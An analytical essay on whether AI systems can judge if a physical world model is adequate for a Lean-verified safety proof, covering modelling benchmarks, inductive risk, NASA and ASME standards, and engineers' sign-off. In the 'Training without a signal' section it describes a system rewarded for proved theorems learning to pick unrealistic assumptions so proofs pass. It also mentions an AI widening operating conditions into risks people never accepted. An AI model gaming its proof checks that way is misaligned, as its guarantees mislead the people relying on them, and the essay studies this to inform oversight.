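*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent AI models on 18 contest problems. The models worked as agents that could read the data files and write and run programs, but had no internet access. A program compared their final numbers with those in prize-winning human papers. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 63.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a far cheaper model, scored 59.8%.

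Astra averaged 82.9% on the problems from a Chinese contest, which tend to be engineering tasks with well-defined answers, but only 46.2% on the more open-ended ones from an international contest. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. In one problem about momentum in tennis, competent people modelled the same situation differently, as they had in the blind prediction exercises. Ten of 11 prize-winning papers concluded that momentum exists, and one concluded that it does not. An AI model scores 91% if it agrees with the majority and 9% if it agrees with the dissenter, even if its analysis is sound.

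Human reference answers can also be wrong. In a problem about the speed of people in a dragon dance, the reference paper's answer exceeded the problem's speed limit, while the AI models found a feasible one. Wu and colleagues discovered this because they check whether answers are feasible as well as how close they are to the reference.

Part of that check is a set of 624 statements proved in Lean. One problem is to design a field of mirrors that concentrates sunlight to produce at least 60 megawatts, with each mirror mounted between 2 and 6 m high. Lean can prove that a reported power of 61 megawatts is at least 60 and that a reported height of 4 m is within the limits. Wu and colleagues state that this does not show whether the field would produce that much power. The proofs check that the reported numbers meet the requirements but do not validate the model used to calculate them.

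The scoring also does not cover the assumptions, because each agent submits only a file of final numbers. An agent that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel gets full marks, while one that carefully justifies an unusual assumption may lose marks. The results show that the newest models can carry out a long modelling task and obtain sensible figures, but not how often they make assumptions without stating them.

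### Whether the model is good enough for a safety claim

None of these five tests requires an AI system to decide whether a model is adequate for a particular safety claim. For the stopping car, the question would be whether assuming constant deceleration at 4 m/s² is accurate enough to support the claim that the car stops within 60 m on every road where it will drive. A good answer would give the regime of validity, an error bound and the evidence for both. A good answer could also be that the available data cannot support the claim.

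The nine parts of a task in Somasekharan and colleagues' test don't include such an error bound. Their simulated user also knows every fact the test requires, and answers any other question by telling the model to make a reasonable assumption. That is acceptable in an exercise but dangerous in a safety proof. An engineer who doesn't know how slippery a road gets should measure it or assume the worst. Somasekharan and colleagues warn that a high score does not certify safety.

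The other tests come closer in some respects. Liu and colleagues give marks for validation, one of the stages where the models they tested did worst. The limit on how far a building may lean is a real safety requirement, but the program checks it in the simulated building, so a model that is too stiff can pass when the real building would fail. Lei and colleagues accept answers up to 10% too high or too low, whereas a safety claim usually tolerates error in only one direction.

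A test of adequacy would also need measurements that neither the AI system nor its designers had seen, and conditions in which the obvious model fails. NREL's exercise tested human experts against unseen measurements and, once the blades stalled, largely met the second requirement too. The five AI tests instead measure correctness against a hidden specification, a set of expert criteria, an empirical formula, a published solution or the answers in human papers.

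## Whether the judgment can be automated

Nobody has yet tested whether an AI system can tell if a model is good enough for a safety claim, so the debate about whether one could rests mostly on arguments. Sceptics often run together three claims:

- **Impossibility:** no autoformalizer could ever make these choices.
- **Unreliability:** no autoformalizer yet makes them reliably.
- **Oversight:** nobody should leave an autoformalizer to make them alone.

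Someone can accept that automated judgment is unreliable today and that it needs oversight without believing that automating it is impossible. A medical student can't yet operate reliably but may learn to, and a hospital may require a second signature on some prescriptions even from its best doctors.

The claim that these choices cannot be automated is worth discussing only if it means that competent engineers have an ability no program could match. Engineers sometimes choose bad models too, as the sinking of Sleipner A showed, so a program need not be infallible to refute the claim. A single AI system would refute it by choosing models for unfamiliar systems, with regimes of validity and error bounds that hold up against new measurements as often as those of good engineers.

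Refuting the unreliability claim takes many successes. By the 3/n rule, an AI system would have to produce about 300 error bounds without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that at most 1% of its bounds fail. The bounds would also have to be about as narrow as those of experts, because otherwise a system could pass by always giving extremely wide ones.

Measurements alone cannot refute the oversight claim, because it also concerns who may impose a risk on whom. The claim would not hold for a given kind of system if human review did not make the models any safer and the people exposed to the risk had already decided how much of it to accept.

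### Training without a signal

Developers can also use Lean's check of each attempted proof as a training signal for AI systems. Lean cannot check whether a world model is accurate, since a model in which a car brakes at 8 m/s² compiles as well as one in which it brakes at 4 m/s². If developers reward a system for each safety theorem it proves, the system may learn to choose unrealistic assumptions that make the theorems easy to prove, such as a reaction time of zero.

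Lean is not the only source of feedback, which weakens this argument. Kabra and colleagues point out that engineers can test physical models in a way that isn't possible in mathematics, by comparing predicted measurements with real ones during test runs. For example, they can brake a car on a track and score the model by the gap between the predicted and actual stopping distances.

Such a score can still favour the wrong model. Suppose engineers have recorded 10,000 stops from 20 m/s, ten of them on ice, where the car needed 100 m instead of the usual 50 m. A model that ignores ice is off by 1.8 m on an ordinary stop and by 50 m on ice, for an average error of 1.85 m. A second model allows for ice and is off by 2 m on every stop. The first model gets the better score, although a car that relied on it could crash on an icy road. Engineers could correct this by penalising dangerous underestimates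 more heavily, but someone has to choose the penalty. If none of the recorded stops were on ice, no penalty would help, because the data would contain no underestimates on ice to penalise.

An AI system could do better by looking for conditions where its candidate models' predictions differ and requesting a test there. The predictions of the two models above differ by about 50 m on ice, so a single stop on a frozen test track would distinguish between them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a related remedy for machine-learned models, which tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations. They propose that the system infer a probability distribution over many world models from the data instead of settling on one. The exact calculation is usually infeasible, but they expect approximations to become practical. However, if all the candidate models treat every road as dry, their predictions will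 agree and nothing will prompt a test on ice.

That leaves conditions that no candidate model represents, and conditions too rare or dangerous to test, such as a reactor accident. People have no measurements for these either, so engineers extrapolate from mechanisms they understand. The training-signal argument doesn't rule out an AI system doing the same. It gives a good reason to expect AI to be worse at choosing models than at proving theorems, which supports the unreliability claim, but it doesn't show that a machine can't make the choice.

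### Facts that are not in the text

An autoformalizer given only a written description may lack facts that determine whether a model is adequate. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) gave the example of a hypothesis that a batch of vaccine contains no active polio virus, which doesn't include whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys. Similarly, a statement that a car brakes at 4 m/s² doesn't include whether its owner will tow a trailer.

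This argument assumes that an AI system has only text to work from, but it could also ask the owner, read sensors, look up the weather and run experiments. Kabra and colleagues imagine robots that formalize unfamiliar situations as they encounter them, using camera and sensor data instead of a written problem. Some facts will remain unknown, such as what a future owner will do with a building, but an engineer doesn't know them either and can only state which uses the proof covers.

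Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argues that some information will always be missing. According to Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, nobody can completely specify harm for a system if harm is defined externally to the system's specifications. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, summarises the argument as an inequality. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful, and let S be the AI system's specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is beforehand. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I(O;S) is the number of those bits that the specification supplies. The theorem states that if H(O) is greater than zero, then

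I(O;S) < H(O),

regardless of how much data the system has or how well it learns.

Young derives this from the externality of O and the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about its source. But the data processing inequality allows I(O;S) to equal H(O). Suppose O is a fair coin toss and S is a correct written record of it. The toss is external to the record, but I(O;S) and H(O) are both one bit, so the strict inequality fails.

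The definition of mutual information shows what the theorem needs:

I(O;S) = H(O) − H(O|S),

where H(O|S) is the uncertainty about O that remains for someone who knows S. The strict inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains. If "external" only means that O originates outside the specification, the coin is a counterexample. If it means that the specification never fully determines O, the theorem assumes its conclusion. Young may still be right that no finite set of rules captures harm, since the word is ambiguous and depends on context. The support for that view comes from philosophy and from experience in fields such as medicine, and the inequality only restates it.

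A safety proof also doesn't need a complete model. Suppose a car's deceleration is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6 or 7 m/s², which is two bits of uncertainty. A model that includes only the lower bound of 4 m/s² removes none of this uncertainty, so the ratio I(O;S)/H(O), which Young proposes as a measure of alignment quality, is zero. But a stopping distance calculated with 4 m/s² is safe in all four cases.

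The ratio can also be high for a model that fails in rare but dangerous conditions. Suppose the deceleration takes one of eight equally likely values, and the model gives the correct one except on ice, where it gives one of the eight at random. If one stop in a thousand is on ice, the ratio is 99.6%, but the car may crash on every icy stop.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) addresses the more useful question of how much information safety requires. For an AI agent that pursues a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes), it derives a minimum amount of information that the designers' reward function must carry about the true one for the agent to reach a given safety threshold. It also describes conditions under which this amount is prohibitively large. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning one gives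 no information about the others. Such independence is rare in physical models. For example, a brake test at 20 m/s also gives information about braking at 19 m/s, and Newton's laws connect both with every other speed.

### Rules that need judging

Suppose an AI system follows the rule that a model is adequate if its predictions come within 10% of the measurements in 50 tests. Someone has to judge whether that rule suits the case. A second rule for deciding when to use the first would need judging as well, and so on without end. If every judgment required a prior rule, no program could classify a model as adequate.

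Engineers face the same regress. They end it by relying on habits that they acquired from many cases and can't fully put into words, and they correct those habits after failures. Bridge builders in the 1870s had no complete justification for their methods, and they improved those methods after many bridges fell. A neural network also acquires much of what it does from examples rather than explicit rules. Because of this regress, nobody can reduce modelling judgment entirely to written rules, but that limit doesn't distinguish people from machines.

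The same reply applies to a result by Young about an AI system that checks whether it has understood its instructions. In a highly simplified version, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the instructions restrict which meanings can occur together. With 30 such terms there are more than a billion combinations. Young proved that deciding whether any combination satisfies these restrictions is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. That limit concerns the hardest cases and applies equally to human readers. Programs often solve problems of this type with thousands of variables.

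If the reviewer is a copy of the AI model that wrote the design, both may overlook the same hazards, just as ice can block two sensors at once. Human experts share blind spots too, and their median prediction for the bridge column was far from the measurements. But a single AI model may write thousands of designs, so one shared mistake could affect all of them.

### How sure is sure enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that choosing what to accept in science always involves ethics. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned as follows:

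1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

We would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be worse. Philosophers now call this reasoning the argument from inductive risk.

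The 3/n rule for failure-free trials depends on such a decision, because the 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 99.9% confidence it becomes about 7, so a million miles without a failure support an upper bound of about seven failures per million miles instead of three. Nothing about the car determines which level to use. According to a statistics textbook that Rudner quotes, the usual levels became established without any rigid theoretical justification.

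Jeffrey replied that scientists should supply probabilities and let each user decide, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose tests make it 99.95% probable that a batch of vaccine is safe, or odds of about 2,000 to 1. Using the vaccine is then worthwhile if an infection would be less than about 2,000 times as bad as a successful vaccination is good. A vet might put that ratio at 100 for monkeys and use the batch, while a doctor who puts it at 100,000 for children would reject it. Both can use the same probability, even though any single verdict on the vaccine would be wrong for one of them.

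This suggests that an AI system should offer a choice of proofs rather than declare one model adequate. Take the brakes whose deceleration averages 6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², and assume a normal distribution. At 20 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 s, the options might be:

| Deceleration assumed in the proof | Required distance | Real brakes are weaker than assumed |
|---|---|---|
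| 5.4 m/s² | 47.0 m | once in 44 stops |
| 5.1 m/s² | 49.2 m | once in 740 stops |
| 4.8 m/s² | 51.7 m | once in 32,000 stops |

The stopping theorem applies to all three rows. A regulator can pick one by weighing road space against risk, and the AI system doesn't have to make that decision.

Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply, and argued that anyone who states that a probability is 99.95% has accepted a hypothesis about that probability, and so must again decide that the evidence is strong enough. The last column of the table, for instance, depends on someone's decision that the normal distribution is accurate enough so far from the average. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that this objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view and that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

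Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's more recent defenders have refuted neither Jeffrey nor the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi held that decisions about how to act presuppose value judgments but decisions about what to believe don't.

Levi's distinction makes little difference to safety proofs, because people accept them to let a machine operate, which is a decision to act. Jeffrey's proposal helps more, but only with quantities that the author leaves open. An author who omits the slope of the road has already decided that it doesn't matter enough to include, and no finite list of options could leave every such decision open. Part of the choice of model is therefore a value judgment, whoever makes it.

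### Giving the values as instructions

Human engineers rarely set the acceptable level of risk themselves. Aviation regulators tell airliner designers how rare a catastrophic failure has to be, and they could give an AI system the same number. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to contain society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. One option is a societal risk curve, which sets how often accidents of each size may happen. It might allow an accident with one death once a century and an accident with 100 deaths once in 100,000 years. The AI system could then calculate how accurate its model has to be.

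Dalrymple and colleagues add that it should be possible to satisfy the specification completely, so that the AI system has no reason to keep optimising. An instruction to make a car as safe as possible would not meet this condition, because the system could keep reducing risk until the car was never driven.

Instructions don't cover questions that their writers didn't foresee. A limit on collisions doesn't settle whether a self-driving car may block an ambulance, or whether it may shift risk from its passengers to pedestrians. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this problem to that of incomplete contracts, which economists and legal scholars have long studied. Real contracts don't specify what to do in every possible situation, and people interpret them with the help of a supporting structure outside the contract. A builder who agrees to install a handrail knows without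 being told that it has to bear a person's weight. The paper proposes research on AI systems that could reproduce the reasoning people use to connect a contract to this outside structure.

The hardest cases are value judgments that look like technical details. Suppose an AI system has to choose how long the green light should last at a pedestrian crossing 12 m wide. If it models everyone as walking at the average speed of 1.2 m/s, ten seconds are enough. Someone who walks at 0.8 m/s needs 15 seconds and would still be 4 m from the kerb after ten. By choosing the average speed, the system would have decided that slower people may be caught in the road.

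People can therefore delegate value judgments that they have already made and can state. For other value judgments, the AI system has to detect that a modelling choice affects who bears a risk, and then ask. In the tests on incomplete simulation requests, the AI models often failed to ask even about missing physical facts, so there is little reason for confidence that they would reliably detect a missing value judgment. Better models could be more reliable.

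### Does a world model only move the problem?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, welcomes formal verification as one method among several. But he argues that combining a world model, a specification and a verifier moves the problem without solving it, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen. He estimates that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

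Hatfield-Dodds also mentions an easily overlooked idealization. Neural networks calculate with rounded numbers, but a verifier may treat those numbers as exact. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so a proof that x + 1 is always greater than x holds for real numbers but not for the program.

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig stated the objection more generally in a reply to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024). He wrote that one can only prove things about formal models, and all models are wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what a guarantee about the real world guarantees.

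Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the proof can take the model's uncertainty into account. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world. This is true of threat modelling too, where the model is usually written in prose and gaps in the reasoning are harder to find. The answer to Heitzig's question is therefore that a proof guarantees only that the system cannot violate the specification if all the assumptions are true.

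That doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's point about how experts should spend their time. When AI writes the proofs, experts have more time to examine the assumptions, which weakens his objection. But his diagnosis is still right, because if an autoformalizer only translates and proves, someone else must compare the assumptions with reality.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue from the scenarios that people fear most, many of which involve an AI system that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably. Such a system would need an accurate understanding of the world, so if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This counts against the impossibility claim less than it may appear to, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate along only one path to the goal, while a safety proof has to cover every path. What a neural network has learned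 is also not yet a model that people can read and check.

Heitzig suggested that guarantees should rest on worst-case reasoning rather than on probabilities alone. Jeffrey had criticised a statistical form of this idea, the minimax rule, which picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. In his example, the first option loses 7 under one hypothesis and 0 under another, while the second loses 4 and 2 respectively. Minimax picks the second. But if the first hypothesis has a probability of only 10%, the first option loses 0.7 on average and the second loses 2.2.

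Jeffrey thought the minimax rule treats nature as a malevolent opponent. He allowed that maximum caution is sometimes right, but said there was no account of when it is. AI safety is one such case, because a hostile person or AI system really would look for the worst outcome. But someone still has to choose which possibilities to include, and that choice, like any error bound, can be too wide or too narrow.

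### How fast progress changes the picture

Anyone who claims that AI cannot yet choose models reliably should name the systems tested and the date, because the claim may be obsolete within months. On the kinematics problems, o3 did far better than the older GPT-4o, and Kabra and colleagues expect further gains as language models improve. Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also came years sooner than mathematicians had expected.

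But these gains came on tasks where a program could check the result against a known answer or a formal statement. They don't show that judgments about adequacy are improving at the same rate, and there is no series of measurements to calculate a trend from. The claim that models are unreliable at these judgments rests on older models' weak results in related tests and on the lack of any demonstration that current models do better.

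A direct test could copy the blind prediction exercises, using a few hundred physical systems with a safety claim about each. AI systems and human engineers could ask questions and order a limited number of measurements before submitting their models and error bounds. The organisers would record how often the real error exceeded the bound, how wide the bounds were and how often each contestant declined to give a bound. An AI system that did as well as the engineers would refute the impossibility claim. If fewer than about 1% of its bounds failed, there would also be a good case for calling it reliable on systems of that kind.

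Rapid progress is not evidence for or against the other two claims. If a logical barrier existed, progress on other tasks wouldn't remove it. The barriers proposed so far fail for reasons that applied equally before the recent advances. An AI system also doesn't gain permission to decide how much risk other people should bear just because it becomes more skilled.

### Leaving an AI to choose alone

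Even advocates of guaranteed safety value human review. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 2 is a machine-learned model that people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to specific human-made models. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the model fully, although an AI system may have helped write it. Level 4 models are formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Level 5 replaces the world model with specifications proved for all possible worlds.

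Review improves safety only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI system chooses a flawed model in 1% of cases. If reviewers correct half of these but introduce flaws into 1% of the sound models, the share of flawed models rises to about 1.5%. There is no good evidence yet that AI systems choose well enough for this to be a concern, but it could become one. The case for oversight would then depend more on the value judgments.

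That part of the case can also be weaker for particular tasks. The people affected might agree on a risk limit, on the conditions in which the physical system may operate and on who bears the remaining risk. An AI system that chose between two models of air resistance within those limits would be making a technical decision. If it extended the operating conditions to icy roads, it would expose people to a risk they had not accepted.

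This distinction is urgent for the robots that Kabra and colleagues envisage, because a robot that formalizes a situation while moving through it can't wait for an expert to review the result. People would have to decide in advance which assumptions the robot may revise by itself, such as lowering its estimate of grip on a wet floor, and which changes require it to stop and ask. Raising the estimate deserves more caution than lowering it, because overestimating grip could make the robot hit someone, while underestimating it would slow the robot down.

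## Who answers for the assumptions

People can review an assumption or take responsibility for it only if they can find it. In a Lean proof about a physical system, an author can write an assumption as a hypothesis of the theorem, declare it as an axiom, or build it into a definition.

A hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement. The stopping car theorem holds if b is positive and the gap is at least v²/(2b) + vr, and anyone who applies it has to prove both conditions. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof and makes available to every later theorem. If a developer declares as an axiom that every car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, later theorems don't have to mention braking, so they look stronger than they are.

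Suppose a colleague who models winter driving adds an axiom that some cars brake at only 2 m/s². The two axioms contradict each other, so Lean will accept a proof of any statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* demonstrates this by using a single false axiom to prove that 2 = 5 in one line, and warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent. If the two developers had written their claims as hypotheses, a theorem with both would be worthless, because no set of cars satisfies both, but the rest of the project would be unaffected.

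Lean's command #print axioms lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it relies on indirectly through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics usually needs at most three standard logical axioms, such as the axiom of choice. If an author has skipped part of a proof with Lean's placeholder "sorry", that appears in the list too. A project can run the command automatically so that an update to someone else's library can't add a new axiom unnoticed.

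However, the command lists only axioms. A theorem with the hypothesis that every car brakes at 8 m/s², even on ice, gets the same clean report as one with a realistic hypothesis. Reviewers therefore also have to read the theorem's statement and every definition it uses.

### Moving assumptions out of the definitions

Authors can make that reading easier by replacing constants with variables. The stopping car theorem treats the distance d to the obstacle as constant, which hides the assumption that the obstacle stands still. If the author instead writes o(t) for the obstacle's position at time t, the proof needs the hypothesis that o(t) is never less than d. A lorry driving away satisfies this hypothesis, but an oncoming one doesn't. A reviewer can see the condition without knowing how the proof works.

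The same method exposes the assumption that the brakes reach full force at once. The condition is that the car's deceleration a(t) is at least b from time r until the car stops. Brakes that take 0.4 s to build up to 4 m/s² violate this condition if r is 0.5 s. Raising r to 0.9 s satisfies it but increases the required gap from 60 m to 68 m.

An AI system could try this with every constant in a model, since Lean immediately shows which proofs fail. But the method can't reveal an effect the model leaves out, such as the slope of the road.

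### Eight postulates in place of an argument

Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, wrote out the assumptions behind a famous result in theoretical physics. In 1994 Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten found the exact low-energy behaviour of a simplified relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. In their solution, the geometry of a family of curves determines the forces. Physicists trust the solution because three independent methods of calculation agree. Nobody can prove it, because a proof would first require a rigorous construction of the quantum theory, which is a large part of a Millennium Prize problem.

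Douglas writes the physical reasoning as eight named hypotheses, H0 to H7, instead of attempting that proof, and uses Lean to check what follows from them. H2, for example, is the assumption that the low-energy description breaks down exactly where some charged particle loses its mass. For the simplest version of the theory, he proves that a solution exists and is unique, apart from the choice of which charges to call electric and which magnetic.

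Douglas reserves Lean's `axiom` command for mathematics. The simplest case uses five such axioms, all textbook theorems that nobody has yet proved in Mathlib. For the uniqueness theorem, `#print axioms` lists two of these and the three logical axioms. His physical inputs are hypotheses, so `#print axioms` doesn't list them, although he writes that it shows which physical inputs a result depends on. A reader has to find them in the theorem's statement, where several are bundled under one name.

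Eight hypotheses are much easier to review than a long argument, but several of Douglas's first versions were wrong in ways that Lean could not detect. H6 described a function as a known part plus a series of corrections with unspecified coefficients. The first coefficient could be chosen to make up any difference, so every function satisfied the hypothesis. Similarly, assuming that a car's stopping distance is v²/(2b) plus some correction that may depend on the speed rules out no car that stops. Douglas fixed H6 by requiring the coefficients to scale in a particular way. For any hypothesis that something exists, he recommends asking what prevents someone from working that thing out backwards from the answer.

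H5 had the opposite fault. It required a symmetry that returns everything to its starting point after exactly four applications. In the simplest case, the symmetry multiplies a variable u by a fixed number and must either fix or swap the two points Λ² and −Λ². That number must be 1 or −1, so u returns to its starting value after one or two applications, not four. No theory could satisfy H5, so a theorem that assumed it would not have applied to any theory.

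Douglas also ran 278 numerical checks in separate software. One proposed set of mathematical axioms passed 62 checks at 40-digit precision, but a later review by an AI model found three gaps in what the axioms stated, and he corrected them. He used Claude heavily to develop the project and used Google's and OpenAI's models for cross-checking and review, so the project doesn't show how well human experts alone would have caught such faults.

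No one has observed any of the particles the theory describes, so all these checks compare calculations with other calculations. For a car, each item on the list would also need a measurement, such as a brake test on a wet road.

### Trust by review and trust by reuse

Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish two reasons to trust a formal definition. The first, trust by authority, is that someone other than the author has reviewed it. The second, trust by reuse, is that later work has used it successfully and it has passed tests designed to show whether it is wrong.

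AI writes code faster than people can review it. Suppose an AI system produces a world model with 2,000 definitions overnight. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Krippendorf and colleagues write that people have checked almost none of the code in the huge repositories AI now produces, which removes trust by authority entirely. An AI reviewer helps, but people then have to decide whether to trust that reviewer.

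The community has responded partly by separating the two kinds of code. Physlib has a strictly reviewed core and a second area, PhyslibAlpha, with lighter review. Krippendorf and colleagues also want contributors to understand their work well enough to give an expert talk on it, whether or not AI wrote it. They have a stake in this, since one of them started Physlib and another works for a company that develops AI tools for formalization.

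Reviewers of a safety theorem can skip the proof but must check the world model, so an author who wants a meaningful review has to keep that model small.

AI can strengthen the trust that comes from reusing a definition, because it can quickly write many tests of that definition, but the tests cover only the properties that whoever wrote them thought of. In Douglas's project, for example, one matrix describes how the theory's quantities change along a path around a special point. The physics requires this matrix to be of a type called parabolic, but for a while the code contained a matrix of a different type. The later proofs all succeeded anyway, because that matrix had every property they used.

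If a thousand theorems use the same braking model, that is some evidence that the definition is convenient and consistent, but not that cars brake that way. Cars that stop as the model predicts do provide evidence of that, but only for the roads they drove on.

### How engineering standards scale the evidence

Engineers had to decide how far to trust computer models long before AI could write them. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for models of medical devices. It starts from the context of use, the specific question the model will help answer. According to CMAC's *Stage 3*, the developer then assesses how much the model influences the decision and what would happen if the model were wrong. These two assessments determine how much verification and validation the model needs.

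A company might use a simulation of how badly a heart pump damages blood cells to choose which of three prototypes to test first. A mistake then delays the work by a few weeks. If the simulation replaces the laboratory test, a mistake could harm patients, so the same equations need much stronger evidence. A company that can't get this evidence can narrow the context of use, for example by keeping the laboratory test.

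NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew out of the response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. After foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which was based on tests with pieces hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. The foam had breached the wing, and all seven astronauts died during re-entry.

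The current standard addresses this situation directly. Anyone who uses a model outside the conditions in which it was validated must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and what this could do to the results. NASA also requires a record of:

- every assumption, with the reason for it and its consequences for the intended use
- the model's limits, such as its boundary conditions
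- the uncertainty in the inputs and results, and how the developers estimated it.

A report to decision makers must give the uncertainty as a number or a description, or state clearly that neither is available. It must also include the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. An AI system that followed these rules would have to say so if it left out an error bound, though it could still choose a bad one.

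Like V&V 40, NASA's suggested method rates a model by influence and consequence. Influence is highest when the model is the only evidence, and lowest when there are ample tests of the real system in its real environment. If a proof were the only evidence that a self-driving car stops in time, and a failure could kill someone, NASA would recommend applying every requirement in its standard to the proof's model. If there were also ample road tests, managers and the Technical Authority, an engineering official independent of the project, could decide together how much of the standard to apply. Most safety proofs for advanced AI would resemble the first case, because people want proofs most where testing is too dangerous or too slow.

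NASA also scores verification and validation separately, each from 0 to 4, and advises against combining the two scores. A proof checked in Lean could help a model score well on verification. But the same model would score 0 on validation if nobody had compared it with a real system or other reference data, however rigorous the proof.

The standard requires developers to report the scores but sets no minimum. NAFEMS, an engineering simulation association, says in *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work* that the standard prescribes a level for each degree of risk, but the 2024 text leaves the thresholds to each project. NAFEMS reports that the V&V 40 committee likewise wanted each organisation to be responsible for determining its own risk.

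Szabó, who works for a simulation software company, objects that compliance with the ASME and NASA standards shows only that a developer has carried out the right activities, not that the predictions are reliable enough for the decision they support. He is right that a team can document an assumption perfectly and still be wrong about it. NASA partly meets the objection by requiring each project to set acceptance criteria for validation and uncertainty, and to warn decision makers if the model doesn't meet them. But if the project sets a weak criterion, an unreliable model can still pass.

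### The engineer's signature

In the US, the law requires a state-licensed engineer to seal the plans for many structures. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which the model law for state licensing defines as direct control and personal supervision. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers also forbids members from signing plans in fields where they lack competence, or plans prepared without their direction and control.

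These rules don't prevent engineers from using software. Engineers have long sealed designs based on finite element programs that they didn't write and could not check line by line. They can use AI in a similar way, choosing the boundary conditions, checking the results by hand calculation and rejecting a model that looks wrong. But an engineer who seals whatever complete design an AI system produces is not in direct control of the work, even if the design is good.

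Regulators have begun to apply the older approach to AI. In a draft published in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that drug companies assess an AI model by how much it influences a decision and how serious an error would be. The draft covers models that make predictions, such as which patients are at low risk of a dangerous side effect. It doesn't cover AI systems that write the equations for a bridge or a braking car, but the same two criteria would apply there.

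The table shows one way to divide the work for a safety proof.

| Choice | Who can propose it | What evidence can check it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealizations | AI system or engineer | Size and direction of the omitted effect, comparison with a more detailed model, experiments | The responsible engineer |
| Boundary conditions | AI system or engineer, with the people who operate and maintain the machine | Inspection, operating records, monitoring | The responsible engineer, with the operator's agreement |
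| Error bounds | AI system or engineer, from test data | New measurements across the conditions the proof covers | The responsible engineer, after independent review |
| Acceptable risk | Regulators and the people exposed, with options calculated by an AI system | Accident records and estimates of harm can inform the choice but can't settle it | A regulator or other public body |

Operators appear in the second row because they have to keep the boundary conditions true, for example by leaving a column's bracing in place. The last row differs from the others because accepting a risk is a value judgment. A public body should therefore make that judgment, even if an AI system estimates the risk better than anyone else.

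### Liability without safety

One objection to human sign-off is that a person who can't follow the model only adds someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described how people end up responsible for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. She compared them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology and its makers rather than the driver.

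The objection is correct about some signatures, because a reviewer who approves every model leaves all the flaws in place. This may be worse than having no reviewer, since developers may test less when they expect someone else to catch mistakes. The problem could also grow if AI does all the formalization. Krippendorf and colleagues fear that people would then lose the understanding that comes from doing it themselves, which would leave fewer reviewers able to judge a model.

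One remedy is to ask people to sign only what they can check. A brake engineer may be unable to follow a Lean proof but can judge whether a particular car will brake at 4 m/s² or more on the roads listed. Naming the hypotheses lets different experts take responsibility for different ones. Someone must still check that the hypotheses fit together and that nothing important is missing, which is the hardest part to delegate.

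Organisations can also test their reviewers by inserting known flaws into some of the models, such as an insulated boundary that should be open, and counting how many the reviewers find. A reviewer who finds all of 20 planted flaws misses at most about 14% of similar flaws, at 95% confidence. Organisations should not rely on a reviewer who finds only two of them as the last safeguard, however well qualified that reviewer is.

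Reviewers also need the power to refuse and enough time to use it. Legal liability is more useful when it falls mainly on the company that deploys the system, because the company can pay for more brake tests or postpone the launch, while an individual reviewer with a deadline usually can't do either.

A stricter rule would ban any model that no person can follow. This would make review meaningful, but it could exclude a complicated model that works better than the simple ones. Alternatively, an official could approve an AI system's braking model based on its record in blind tests, without following the model. Regulators already approve some drugs this way, based on clinical trials, although nobody fully understands how the drugs work. But if a catastrophe must happen less than once in a billion hours, no feasible series of tests could show that the rate is that low, so an official who can't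 follow the model has no good basis for signing.
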